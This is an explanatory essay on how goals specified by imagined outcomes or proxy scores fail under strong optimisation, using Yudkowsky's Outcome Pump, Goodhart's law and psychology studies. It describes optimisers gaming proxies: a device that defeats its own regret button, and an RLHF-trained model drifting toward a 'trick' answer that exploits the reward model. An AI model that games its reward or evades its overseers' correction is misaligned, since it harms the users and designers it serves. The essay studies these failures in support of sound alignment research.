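# Why Goals Defined by Similarity to Imagined Outcomes Fail under Strong Optimisation

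## The argument and the terms it needs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, a goal is usually a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. An optimiser is any process that makes high-scoring outcomes more likely, such as a chess program looking for the best move or a sales team working towards a quarterly target. The people who write the rule cannot check it against every outcome, so they picture some outcomes and accept the rule if it ranks those roughly as they would. This tends to work with a weak optimiser, which mostly produces the kinds of outcomes they had in mind. A strong optimiser can also reach outcomes that nobody pictured. If one of these scores even slightly higher than all the rest, the optimiser will produce it, however bad the people who wrote the rule would have found it.

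Folk tales about wishes have long described the same problem. It became a research question when people began asking what goal they could safely give a machine far more capable than themselves.

### An exchange about imperfect goals

A compact statement of the argument appears in a February 2012 comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted many of the early debates about AI risk. The thread follows Luke Muehlhauser's post "A brief tutorial on preferences in AI", which describes the tools AI researchers use to find out and represent what a user prefers. *Preference*, an entry on the site's wiki (pedrochaves, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov, 2012), divides that work into four steps. A system first extracts preferences from the user, for example through questions and answers. Its designers then model them mathematically (checking, say, whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also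 prefers A to C), choose a formal language to represent them, and reason from the result to new conclusions. Muehlhauser hoped the tools would help people think about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

One commenter saw a practical use if developers were forced to launch an AI early. They would at least have an imperfect utility function (a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes) to give it, and they could improve on it later. The reply was that "imperfect" here "essentially means 'arbitrary'", and that nobody facing a tiny target several miles off should spend time practising with a bow. The first commenter had expected a much smaller loss, because even a flawed function would rank survival above death. The result would be a world "slightly suckier in a possibly non-obvious way",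 like an arrow that hits the target but misses the bullseye. Someone would have to test that "slightly" did not turn out to mean "extremely", and the commenter conceded that nobody yet knew how.

A further reply gave the reason for the pessimism. An inaccurate preference is like a wish put to a genie that has great power and no concern for the wisher. The genie in effect tests the wish on every future it can bring about, whereas the person has compared the wish with what they want only on the futures they can imagine. A single future is enough to do the damage: one that looks wildly implausible to the person and fulfils the wish a little better than the others. That future happens, even if the person would call it morally horrible, and a wish with few "points of contact" with what the person wants leaves room for many like it. Another participant recalled an episode of *The X-Files* in which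 Mulder wishes for peace on earth and the genie removes the earth's population, after which he writes out his third wish in great detail. (The thread also contains a proposed escape, which is to rank everything unimagined low.)

The two sides disagree about how errors in the function affect outcomes. On the hopeful view, a small error causes a small loss. On the other view, the size of the error, as a person would measure it on familiar cases, is almost no guide to the loss. Nobody in the thread offered a calculation, and the archery comparison does not settle the matter. An arrow aimed slightly off lands near the bullseye because small changes in aim cause small changes in where it lands. A search that uses a slightly wrong score may end far from the intended outcome, depending on what other outcomes it could find.

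### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described an earlier and more detailed version of the genie in that reply, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that grants wishes without having a mind. He added a note in 2024 to stress that his point was the complexity of human values, and that he was making no claim about what an AI could understand.

The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the user will flip the coin and see heads. Users can also give each outcome its own reset probability, using what Yudkowsky calls the future function. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. For a mysterious machine that spits out money, the user might set a reset probability of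 99.999999% for a payout of 10 dollars and 99.99999% for a payout of 100 dollars. Both payouts nearly always trigger a reset, but the larger one is ten times as likely to avoid one, so the user can end up with a large payout without knowing the largest possible one.

The general rule follows from the set-up. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that outcome $x$ would have had without the device, and $r(x)$ its reset probability. A run that produces $x$ survives with probability $1 - r(x)$, and the device keeps rerunning until something survives, so the chance that $x$ is what finally happens is proportional to

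$$p(x) \cdot (1 - r(x)).$$

All that matters about an outcome, therefore, is how likely it was anyway and how well it scores, not whether anyone would welcome it.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The pump takes no instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the device match it, and extends the match to everything physically connected to the head, which selects her whole body. The user then defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building, so that the probability of a reset falls as she gets further away. The user presses Enter and looks round for a fire engine or a strong, fast runner who could rescue her. Then the gas main under the building explodes, and the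 blast throws her shattered body into the air and rapidly away from the building's former centre.

Some invented numbers, not taken from the story, show how the rule can make the explosion more likely than the rescue. Suppose a rescuer would have arrived in time in one case out of ten, and the gas main would have exploded in one case out of 10,000. The explosion starts out a thousand times less likely. But if the desperate user has set the future function so steeply that the greater distance survives 10,000 times as often, the explosion ends up ten times more likely than the rescue. With a gentle enough setting, the rescue would have remained more likely.

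The pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, so the pump should avoid anything upsetting enough to make someone reach for it. When the user does reach for it, a burning beam falls out of the sky and kills them before they can press it. The pump is still following the rule above. Its designers wanted futures without regret, but they penalised button presses. Futures without a press include those in which the user is content and those in which the user is dead or otherwise unable to press the button. After the explosion, only the second kind is left.

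Adding exceptions to the wish does not fix it. If the user forbids explosions, by giving a reset probability of about 1 to any future that scatters the building materials over too large a volume, the mother may instead fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. That outcome may involve less distance than a rescue would, but people fall from the windows of burning buildings fairly often, so it starts with a higher probability in $p(x)$. Yudkowsky then drafts a mock-legal wish that excludes exploding the building, crumbling its walls until it has no boundaries, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a worker can carry the body away. Each clause records one judgement that the user would have made on seeing one particular future. If the user kept adding clauses, the wish would eventually become a table with an entry for every path the world could take. Nobody can write that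 table, for the same reason that nobody programs chess by listing a move for every position.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." One failed wish, even with several failed patches, could not support such a general claim, so he adds several comparisons. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatised, so a fireman at the door is better than a giant purple monster that seizes her and carries her out, though the monster is better than the fire. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island would be better than death but much worse than bringing her home. The user would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would rather save the dog too. The user would not accept another person's death, but may have to stop and think if that person were a convicted murderer. All these judgements fit into a human brain, so some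 finite description covers them, but it need not be short. The user also cannot tell in advance which of them will matter, since that depends on which path the device takes.

This is good evidence that a complete statement of what the user wants would be long, but weaker evidence that every shorter statement is unsafe. Whether a shorter statement is safe also depends on the optimiser, and Yudkowsky himself distinguishes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe. If the pump could only slightly change the odds of a passer-by looking up, distance from the building would have been an adequate wish.

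### The same story without the genie

A few terms make it possible to state the argument generally.

A future is a complete way the world could go, including how an outcome comes about and what side effects it has. "Mother outside the building" is a feature shared by many futures, some involving a fireman and some a gas explosion, rather than a single future. The true value of a future, $f$, is how good it is by the person's own full judgement. The specification, $g$, is the rule an optimiser uses to score futures, such as the distance from the building. A specification that only approximates true value is a proxy. The considered futures are those the person actually pictured, or saw, when judging whether the specification fits what they want. An unrepresentative future is one that is unlike the considered futures and for which $g$ is a poor guide to $f$. Optimisation pressure is how strongly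 the optimiser concentrates on high scores. For the Outcome Pump, it is the steepness of the future function; for an ordinary search, it might be the number of options compared.

Nobody needs to have written $f$ down, but $f$ may not always exist. A participant in the 2012 thread illustrated this doubt with a flock of a million starlings. A naturalist might find that the flock is 50% more likely to move south than north on winter evenings and call this a preference, although it only emerges from what the individual birds do and could change when the birds change. Some human preferences could be like that. When Yudkowsky asks whether a frozen head awaiting revival is still a person, many readers will find that they have no settled answer. Such gaps don't undermine the argument, which requires only that some futures are clearly bad by the person's own standards, such as the one in which the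 mother's neck is broken.

The table below compares six futures from the story. The distances and the marks out of ten are made up for illustration.

| Future | Considered? | Specification $g$ (metres from the centre) | True value $f$ (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside and dies | yes | 5 | 0 |
| A neighbour gets her to the front steps, badly shaken | yes | 15 | 7 |
| A fireman takes her across the street, unhurt | yes | 40 | 10 |
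| The gas main explodes and throws her body clear | no | 90 | 0 |
| A wormhole drops her on a desert island, alive and alone | no | 5 million | 4 |
| Something flings her body out of the Solar System | no | over 10 trillion | 0 |

Ranking the three considered futures by distance gives the same order as ranking them by true value, so a careful person who checked the specification against all three would find nothing wrong with it. An optimiser limited to those three would do what the person wanted. One that could also cause the explosion would choose it, and one that could bring about any future in the table would choose the one in the last row. The three optimisers have the same specification, supported by the same evidence, and differ only in which futures are available to them.

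From the third row to the fourth, the score rises from 40 to 90 while true value drops from 10 to 0. Overoptimisation is the stage at which further increases in the specification's score lower true value. The decline need not be steady. In the fifth row, the desert island, true value recovers somewhat before it falls again.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them to control the economy. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For example, school test scores track learning reasonably well when little depends on them. Once a school's funding depends on the scores, teachers drill the test, and scores rise faster than learning. In the terms above, $g$ tracks $f$ over the futures that come about when nobody optimises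 for $g$, but optimising for $g$ moves the world towards futures where nobody has observed that relationship.

In its basic form, the law is that the measure loses some or all of its connection with the goal. The result can still be mild. Pupils at the drilled school may still learn more than they did before, only less than the scores suggest, which is roughly the hopeful commenter's "slightly suckier" world. The pessimistic reply is a stronger claim, that the true value of the chosen future can be terrible, and it needs premises beyond the law.

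### Two meanings of similarity

People who explain a goal by similarity can mean either of two things, and the difference affects where the trouble comes from.

Similarity can be a relation between two rankings, which we can call agreement. A specification agrees with what a person wants if it ranks futures in much the same order as the person would. The 2012 reply used similarity in this sense, since the person judges how close the wish comes to their preference and can do so only on imagined futures. The distance score in the Outcome Pump also agrees with the user's preference. It looks nothing like a rescue, but it ranks ordinary futures as the user would.

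Similarity can also be a relation between a future and a picture of the desired outcome, which the person may imagine, describe or illustrate with an example. The specification gives each future a similarity score, a number for how closely it resembles that picture. The Outcome Pump story includes a small instance of this, when a photograph is used to identify the mother. The photograph identifies her correctly, and the disaster comes from the distance measure.

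The table shows how agreement fails. The person has compared $g$ with $f$ only on the considered futures, so the comparison gives no information about the rows marked "no" unless there is some further reason to expect the pattern to continue.

In a variant of the story that uses resemblance instead of distance, the user pictures the mother standing on the pavement across the street, in her blue coat, looking calm. The device scores each future by how closely the scene on the pavement matches the picture. A real rescue scores well but not perfectly, because the mother would have soot on her face and a blanket round her shoulders, and she would probably not look calm. A wax figure in a blue coat could match the picture exactly. So could a future in which the mother stands there, calm and unhurt, after the other residents have burned to death, because the picture does not include them.

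The wax figure and the dead neighbours are different failures. The picture contained details that the user did not care about, such as the clean face, and the good future lost points for not matching them while the wax figure did not. The picture also left out things the user did care about, and the score is the same whatever happens to those. A similarity score has a maximum, which is a perfect match, whereas the mother can always be further away. The maximum stops the optimiser from going to ever greater extremes, but a very large number of futures reach it, and the score does not separate the good ones from the bad. The choice among them then depends on something else, such as which is easiest to bring about, and putting a wax figure on the pavement may well be easier than getting someone out of a fire.

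Resemblance also depends on agreement between the score and a person's own ranking of futures. A person trusts a similarity score because, in the cases they have in mind, futures that look like a rescue are rescues. Their belief that the score ranks futures as they would rests only on the futures they have considered, so the argument applies to both meanings. A similarity score has a further weakness, because the picture is one of the imagined futures and fixes in advance which features will count.

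### The argument in numbered steps

Put generally, the argument has four premises.

1. The person has judged the specification on few futures, namely the considered ones.
2. The optimiser's search covers many more, including futures that the person has never considered.
3. The optimiser selects by the score $g$ alone.
4. Some of the futures that score higher than every considered one are bad by the person's own judgement $f$.

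The optimiser can therefore bring about a bad future even though the specification agreed with the person on everything they considered. If a bad future has the highest score, an optimiser that always takes the maximum will bring it about. If bad futures are scattered among the high scorers, there is a risk of getting one, which depends on how many there are and how the optimiser picks among the high scorers. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post about choosing the future by an unrestricted search through possible worlds, relies on the second, weaker claim. Its siren worlds are bad worlds that would win people over, and if any exist, an unrestricted search has some chance of ending in one.

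Premise 1 is an empirical claim about human psychology. Futures are complete histories of the world, so it is hardly in dispute that nobody can consider more than a tiny fraction of them individually. The more interesting part of the premise is about which futures people leave out. If people considered a fair sample, a handful of futures might be enough to reveal a bad specification. But Yudkowsky thinks the sample is skewed, because plans with extremely bad consequences do not occur to people. For example, a helper asked to get someone's mother out of a fire would never think of blowing up the house.

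Premise 2 is also empirical, and whether it holds depends on the particular optimiser. A thermostat does not satisfy it. A program that compares a few thousand delivery routes satisfies it harmlessly, because every future it can reach is one in which vans drive along roads.

Premise 3 is closer to a definition. It describes an idealised optimiser, which real ones match to varying degrees. The Outcome Pump itself departs from it, because it also weighs how likely each future was to begin with. The idealised optimiser follows its specification perfectly, so the argument concerns a difficulty that would remain even if we knew how to make machines follow instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer similarly sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow its instructions, and argues that people would still find it hard to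 instruct such an AI sensibly.

The mathematical part of the argument is the claim that the person's check cannot rule out premise 4. To prove it, take any set of considered futures that omits at least one future $x$ within the optimiser's reach. Let the specification $g$ equal $f$ on every considered future, score $x$ one point above the best of these, and score every other future below $x$. Then $g$ passes every test the person can run on the considered futures, without error, and its maximum is $x$. Since $x$ could have been any of the omitted futures within reach, even perfect agreement on the considered futures puts no limit on how bad the highest-scoring future can be.

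It also puts no limit on how good the winner can be. By the same construction, $x$ could be a paradise that nobody had thought of. So the proof supports "arbitrary" only in the sense that the check alone does not determine the outcome. It does not show that the outcome will be terrible. It does not even show that a bad outcome is likely, because the specification in the proof is contrived, and nobody writes down a rule that matches their wishes everywhere except for a bonus for one strange future.

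Whether premise 4 holds for the specifications people write or train is therefore an empirical question that has to be answered for each kind of specification. Yudkowsky's comparisons give a reason to expect trouble with short ones. A good future has to be good in many respects at once, and an optimiser that selects by score alone will sacrifice any respect the rule leaves out if doing so raises the score even slightly. Distance from a building is a simple, natural rule that has this fault. The commenter who expected a slightly worse world had a different sort of specification in mind, a utility function learned from evidence about what people prefer that at least ranks living above dying. Neither the proof nor the story shows whether a function of that sort has bad futures at the top of its ranking.

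## Which outcomes people leave out when they judge a goal

The argument's first premise matters most if the few futures that people consider are a skewed sample. The questions for psychology are whether the sample is skewed and whether people notice that anything is missing.

### Plans too bad to come to mind

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) explains Yudkowsky's earlier claim that the worst plans do not occur to people. It describes the brain as a search process that produces solutions ranking high in the person's own preferences. Any practical problem has far too many possible solutions to go through, so an efficient brain never formulates most of the poor ones. A tribe that is running out of food could try hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off its own toes, but nobody has to reject these ideas because they never occur to anyone. People can go wrong when they use the same process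 to guess what something else will do. How an option ranks depends on who or what is ranking it, so another optimiser may begin with the options that the person would have put last.

His main example comes from biology. Before 1966, as he recounts in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others believed that predators would hold back their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Selection among individuals works against this, since foxes that breed freely leave more cubs. The biologists appealed instead to selection among groups: a restrained group would be less likely to die out, and could send colonists into territories where greedier groups had starved. This is possible, but the conditions are demanding. If restraint costs an animal $C$ and gives its neighbours a benefit $B$, it can spread only if

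$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST},$$

where $F_{ST}$ measures how closely related neighbours are on average. In one simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruism that cost 3% of an animal's fitness persisted alongside selfishness in groups of 25 and disappeared in groups of 50.

A decade after the controversy, the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he selected whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days, some for more adults and some for fewer. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper on artificial evolution. In Yudkowsky's telling, the adults in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially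 female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding. This met the specification of a low adult count, but the earlier biologists had pictured animals meeting it by having fewer young.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Wade found changes in fecundity, developmental time and body weight as well as in cannibalism, so cannibalism was only part of the response. The earlier biologists were also trying to explain wild predators, and nobody had asked them to list the ways a beetle population might stay small. Yudkowsky himself attributes much of their error to motivated reasoning, saying they began with an attractive picture of nature in balance and then looked for arguments to support it. Motivated reasoning is a different failing from never having thought of cannibalism, and a single episode told with hindsight is not enough to tell them apart.

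A commenter on the 2008 post objected that human groups short of resources often did find cruel solutions, such as enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he was a good man and assumed other people would think as he did. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of eating the girls, only that it would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists. The outcomes a person leaves out therefore depend on that person's values and surroundings, rather than on a fixed limit to what humans can imagine.

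### What psychologists have measured

In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggest that this habit exists because people can't weigh every possible action, so they make better use of their effort by considering the kinds that are usually worth taking.

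In the first experiment of *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018), one group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount for 40 everyday topics, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. A second group of 100 typed the first number that came to mind for the same topics. For 26 of the 40 topics, the typical first number fell between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as chance would produce. Both judgements helped to predict the first number, but the average was a much stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.77, against 0.18 for the ideal).

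The second experiment used an invented hobby called "flubbing", so that the researchers could control everything participants knew about it. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was good for them and others that more than a few minutes was dangerous. The researchers then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes among those who thought flubbing healthy and 34 among those who thought it harmful. The same people's estimates of the average they had seen were much closer together, at 49 and 41 minutes, so the health information skewed the first number that came to mind more than it skewed beliefs about the average.

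The researchers compared several formulas for how frequency and goodness combine. Adding the two fitted the answers less well than multiplying them:

$$\text{chance that } x \text{ comes to mind} \;\propto\; \text{frequency}(x) \times \text{goodness}(x) + \text{a small constant}.$$

When commonness and goodness are multiplied, a low value for either makes an amount very unlikely to come to mind. If they were added instead, a bad amount could still come to mind because it was very common. With the best-fitting parameters, the goodness factor is about 1 for the healthiest amounts and about 0.05 for the unhealthiest, so a bad amount comes to mind far less often than an equally common good one.

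If something like this holds for futures, the person's check is weakest where it is most needed. The Outcome Pump also multiplies two factors, an outcome's prior probability and its score. The first factor is much the same in both cases. For the second, the person's mind uses something close to true value $f$, whereas the device uses the specification $g$. The device therefore favours futures with low $f$ and high $g$, which the person hardly ever pictures. But nobody has tested whether a formula for minutes of an imaginary hobby also applies to complete histories of the world. The first experiment also suggests that things fail to come to mind more because they are improbable than because they are bad. People may fail to consider a wormhole that drops someone on a desert island mainly because it is bizarre.

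People seem to judge what is possible with less bias when they have time to think. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman describe giving participants short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and asking which actions were possible. Half had 1.5 seconds to answer and half had as long as they liked. The hurried participants tended to treat immoral and irrational actions as impossible. This bias shrank with reflection, according to a summary of the study quoted in Bownds (2017), *A moralistic bias in our default representation of what is possible*. A later study, *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, found a similar difference in adults who learned whether a fictional tool worked better long or short. Their first thoughts leaned towards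 the better length, but their predictions of a random sample did not. (Children aged six to nine leaned towards the ideal in both tasks.) So adults can avoid the bias when the task requires it, at least when they have just seen all the relevant cases. In the stories, the researchers also supplied the immoral action and participants only had to say whether it was possible, whereas someone checking a goal has to think of the bad futures unaided.

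In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) studied that harder task with a train-yard puzzle. Players earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points when a train hit something. In one type of problem, the best move was to flip a switch so that the train hit low-value cargo instead of valuable cargo. In another, it was to push low-value cargo in front of the train to protect valuable cargo further along. The two sacrifices had equivalent outcomes, and neither type of problem appeared in the training rounds. But training had included cases where switching a train away from cargo helped, and had given players no reason to push cargo into a train's path.

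In the first experiment, players solved 94.5% of the switch problems but only 62.5% of the push problems. Once a player had solved one push problem, their success rate on later ones rose by about 13 percentage points, as one would expect if the hard part was thinking of the move. In the second experiment, players with a seven-second limit solved 37% of the push problems, while players who had to wait seven seconds before moving solved 60%. The gain on the switch problems was smaller, from 84% to 96%. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that players thought of the push but disliked the sacrifice, since extra time should not have changed that dislike.

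They then built a program in which a neural network used past experience to propose promising moves and a simulator worked out the consequences. It had the same weakness on push problems, especially when it could run only a few simulations. Without the trained network, performance improved at a similar rate on all the problem types as the number of simulations increased. This suggests that any planner that uses past experience to decide what to examine can fail to consider a move, even if it isn't human and has no moral feelings. More searching reduces the problem.

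The train yard study is imperfect evidence for the argument about goals, because players overlooked a good move that looked bad, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about overlooking a bad plan that scores well. The study does show that past experience shapes which options people examine, and that they can miss an option whose merits they would see at once if they considered it. No participant in any of these experiments had to state a goal, list the ways someone might fulfil it, and compare the list with what a powerful search could find. Most of the tasks involved everyday quantities or small puzzles that people answered online within seconds or minutes, while a person choosing a goal for a powerful machine could think about it for years.

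### Noticing that a list is incomplete

A skewed list would do less harm if people knew how much it left out, since they could then trust their check less. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do know this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to break down the ways a system can fail. Theirs listed reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

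Some participants saw a version of the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People who saw the full tree had put about 39% of failures under those three branches and 8% under "all other problems", so removing the three should have raised the last category to about 47%. It rose only to 14%, and most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches instead. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, so a lack of knowledge about cars doesn't fully explain the error.

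Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants had thought of the missing causes but put them in other categories. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter and finds no branch for it may well count it as battery trouble. If so, the "other" category was small partly because the categories overlap, and the experiment overstates how much people overlooked.

Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that people can sense the gaps in a goal. The participants knew roughly what goes wrong with cars, and the diagram had a line for omissions, yet they still assigned too little to it. Someone who has pictured three ways of getting a person out of a fire has no such line. It is a guess that people are as overconfident about goals as about cars, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on the less familiar subject.

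### Why requests between people usually work

People often give each other very incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. Economists and lawyers have studied a formal version of such instructions, called incomplete contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare these contracts with the reward a designer gives an AI system.

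A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but real parties cannot write one. They fail to foresee some circumstances, and others are too unlikely to be worth negotiating over. Some matter a great deal but would be impossible to prove in court, such as whether an employee really tried. So the written terms cover a small part of what the parties care about, and a contract that rewards only the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest.

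Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell stress that human contracts still work because they are supported by a large structure that the parties did not write. Courts add terms that the document lacks, such as a duty to act in good faith, and trade custom settles what counts as proper work. They borrow an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker whose contract also leaves out vases walks round it. The worker knows that the employer would mind, expects to answer for the damage, and probably doesn't want to break someone's vase anyway.

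Even with this structure, some omissions between people cause harm. A contractor who cares only about the fee may use the cheapest materials that the wording allows, and much of contract law exists because people exploit such gaps. But courts, future customers, ordinary human inhibitions and limited means restrain even a selfish contractor, so the harm is usually limited to a poor job.

Research on what comes to mind suggests a further reason why people can check a goal for a human helper by imagining its outcomes, even without courts or customs to restrain the helper. A human helper thinks of options in much the same way as the person asking. If both leave out strange or appalling plans, the futures the person pictured are a biased sample of all possible futures but a fairly good sample of what the helper might do. The check stops working even between humans when their values differ greatly,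 as those of a slaveholder and a slave did.

When people check a goal by imagining its outcomes, they imagine what a decent human would do with the request. Those outcomes are an unrepresentative sample of what an indifferent optimiser would do, because nothing in its search excludes plans the person never thought of or steers it away from them once it finds them.

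## How a stronger search finds the exceptions

The futures that people leave out are often bizarre, and most bizarre futures are unlikely. Whether an optimiser will still come across them depends mainly on how many futures it compares.

### One bad future in a million

Suppose that one future in a million is bad but outscores all the others. An optimiser draws $N$ futures at random and takes the one with the highest score. It will choose a bad future if even one is among the draws, and the chance of that is

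$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N.$$

This comes to about 0.1% for a search of a thousand futures, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million.

Suppose that the other futures have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that the specification scores each at its true value. Suppose also that the bad futures have a true value of 0 but a score of 11. The chosen future then has an average true value of $(1-10^{-6})^N \cdot 10N/(N+1)$.

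| Futures compared | Chance that a bad one is among them | Average true value of the chosen future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.98 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.68 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

A bigger search gives better results up to about a thousand futures. Beyond that, results barely improve, while the risk keeps growing roughly in proportion to the size of the search. The specification is the same in every row of the table and is exactly right about 999,999 futures in a million. The winning score rises all the way down the table, so the score alone would not reveal the growing risk. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a similar result "Goldilocks' Law", in which a proxy helps an agent of limited capability but leads a sufficiently capable one to catastrophe.

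The formula also applies to a person checking the specification. If they examine a thousand futures drawn at random, they have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong, and a random sample is fairer than the set of futures people actually imagine. Looking at the average wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the bad futures lower the average true value of a random draw by only about five millionths of a point.

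Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to score outputs) picks one. They compare two cases in which answers have the same average quality at every rank except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores. The expected quality of the chosen answer can differ between the two cases by at most

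$$\text{(best possible quality} - \text{worst possible quality)} \times \left(1 - (1-\delta)^N\right).$$

A fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores therefore makes little difference until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$. Even if every result of a small search is excellent, that is poor evidence about how the same specification will perform in a large one.

Real optimisers rarely draw at random. A program that keeps improving the best option it has found might reach an exception after far fewer comparisons, or settle on a good option and never reach one. The one-in-a-million frequency is also invented, and nobody knows the frequency for any real goal.

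### A trick answer with a slightly higher score

A training process can increase optimisation pressure without drawing more options, by shifting probability towards those that score well. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example based on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is a common way to train chatbots, in which developers adjust a language model to score well with a reward model and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trade-off between the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

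$$\text{original probability} \times \exp(\text{score}/\lambda).$$

The Outcome Pump's rule has the same form. A smaller $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure.

In the example, the model can give only three answers, called good, fair and trick. Their original probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Each answer's true quality is the chance that it is acceptable to the user, which is 0.9 for good, 0.6 for fair and 0.4 for trick. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that human raters happened to reward. The trick answer has far more of that feature than the others, so the scores are 0.62 for good, 0.48 for fair and 0.64 for trick.

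| Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance of the trick answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Gans gives the true quality in the top and bottom rows. The values at each $\lambda$ in between, and the average scores, are calculated from his formula, and he does not report them.

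Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the fair answer to the good one, which scores much higher. Once the fair answer has nearly disappeared, further optimisation moves probability from the good answer to the trick answer, which scores 0.02 higher. Quality peaks when $\lambda$ is about 0.035 and falls below its starting level when $\lambda$ drops under about 0.0083. Before any optimisation, score and quality correlate at 0.88 across the model's answers, so the reward model would have done well on an ordinary test.

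Rarity gives less protection here than it does against random draws. The trick answer starts out about 25 times less likely than the good one, and overtakes it when $\lambda$ falls to about 0.006. If it had started out a million times less likely, it would still overtake at about 0.0014. So when the trick answer is 40,000 times rarer, the penalty only has to be about four times weaker for it to overtake the good one, whereas a random search would need 40,000 times as many draws to find it. However, the formula describes the ideal end point of training. In practice, a model learns from answers it produces, and it might never produce one that rare.

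### Four ways a measure can fail

In both examples, a proxy fails under optimisation pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why this can happen.

The regressional variant affects every inexact measure, because it comes from ordinary error. If a score is true value plus some noise, the highest scorers tend to have both high value and noise in their favour, so their true value tends to be lower than their scores. The pupil with the top mark in a class is probably able, but was probably also lucky on the day.

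In the extremal variant, selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those where people observed the link between score and value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the link can then fail. The measure may be a simplification that is accurate enough only in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as the one between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

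In the causal variant, an action taken to raise the measure breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering them, without students learning anything. The adversarial variant involves another agent with different aims. In a traditional but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

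The argument about imagined futures relies mainly on the extremal variant. In the fire, distance from the building correlates with safety among ordinary futures, and the explosion lies outside the range where that holds. Regressional error is also present, but on its own it only makes the result less good than the score suggests. The wax figure on the pavement could count as causal, since it produces the evidence of a rescue without the rescue. However, the argument does not depend on the causal variant, because merely selecting among futures that would have occurred anyway can pick out a bad one. It does not depend on a hostile agent either. An optimiser with a faulty goal may behave somewhat like the cobra breeders, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that such agents cause harm through the other three mechanisms.

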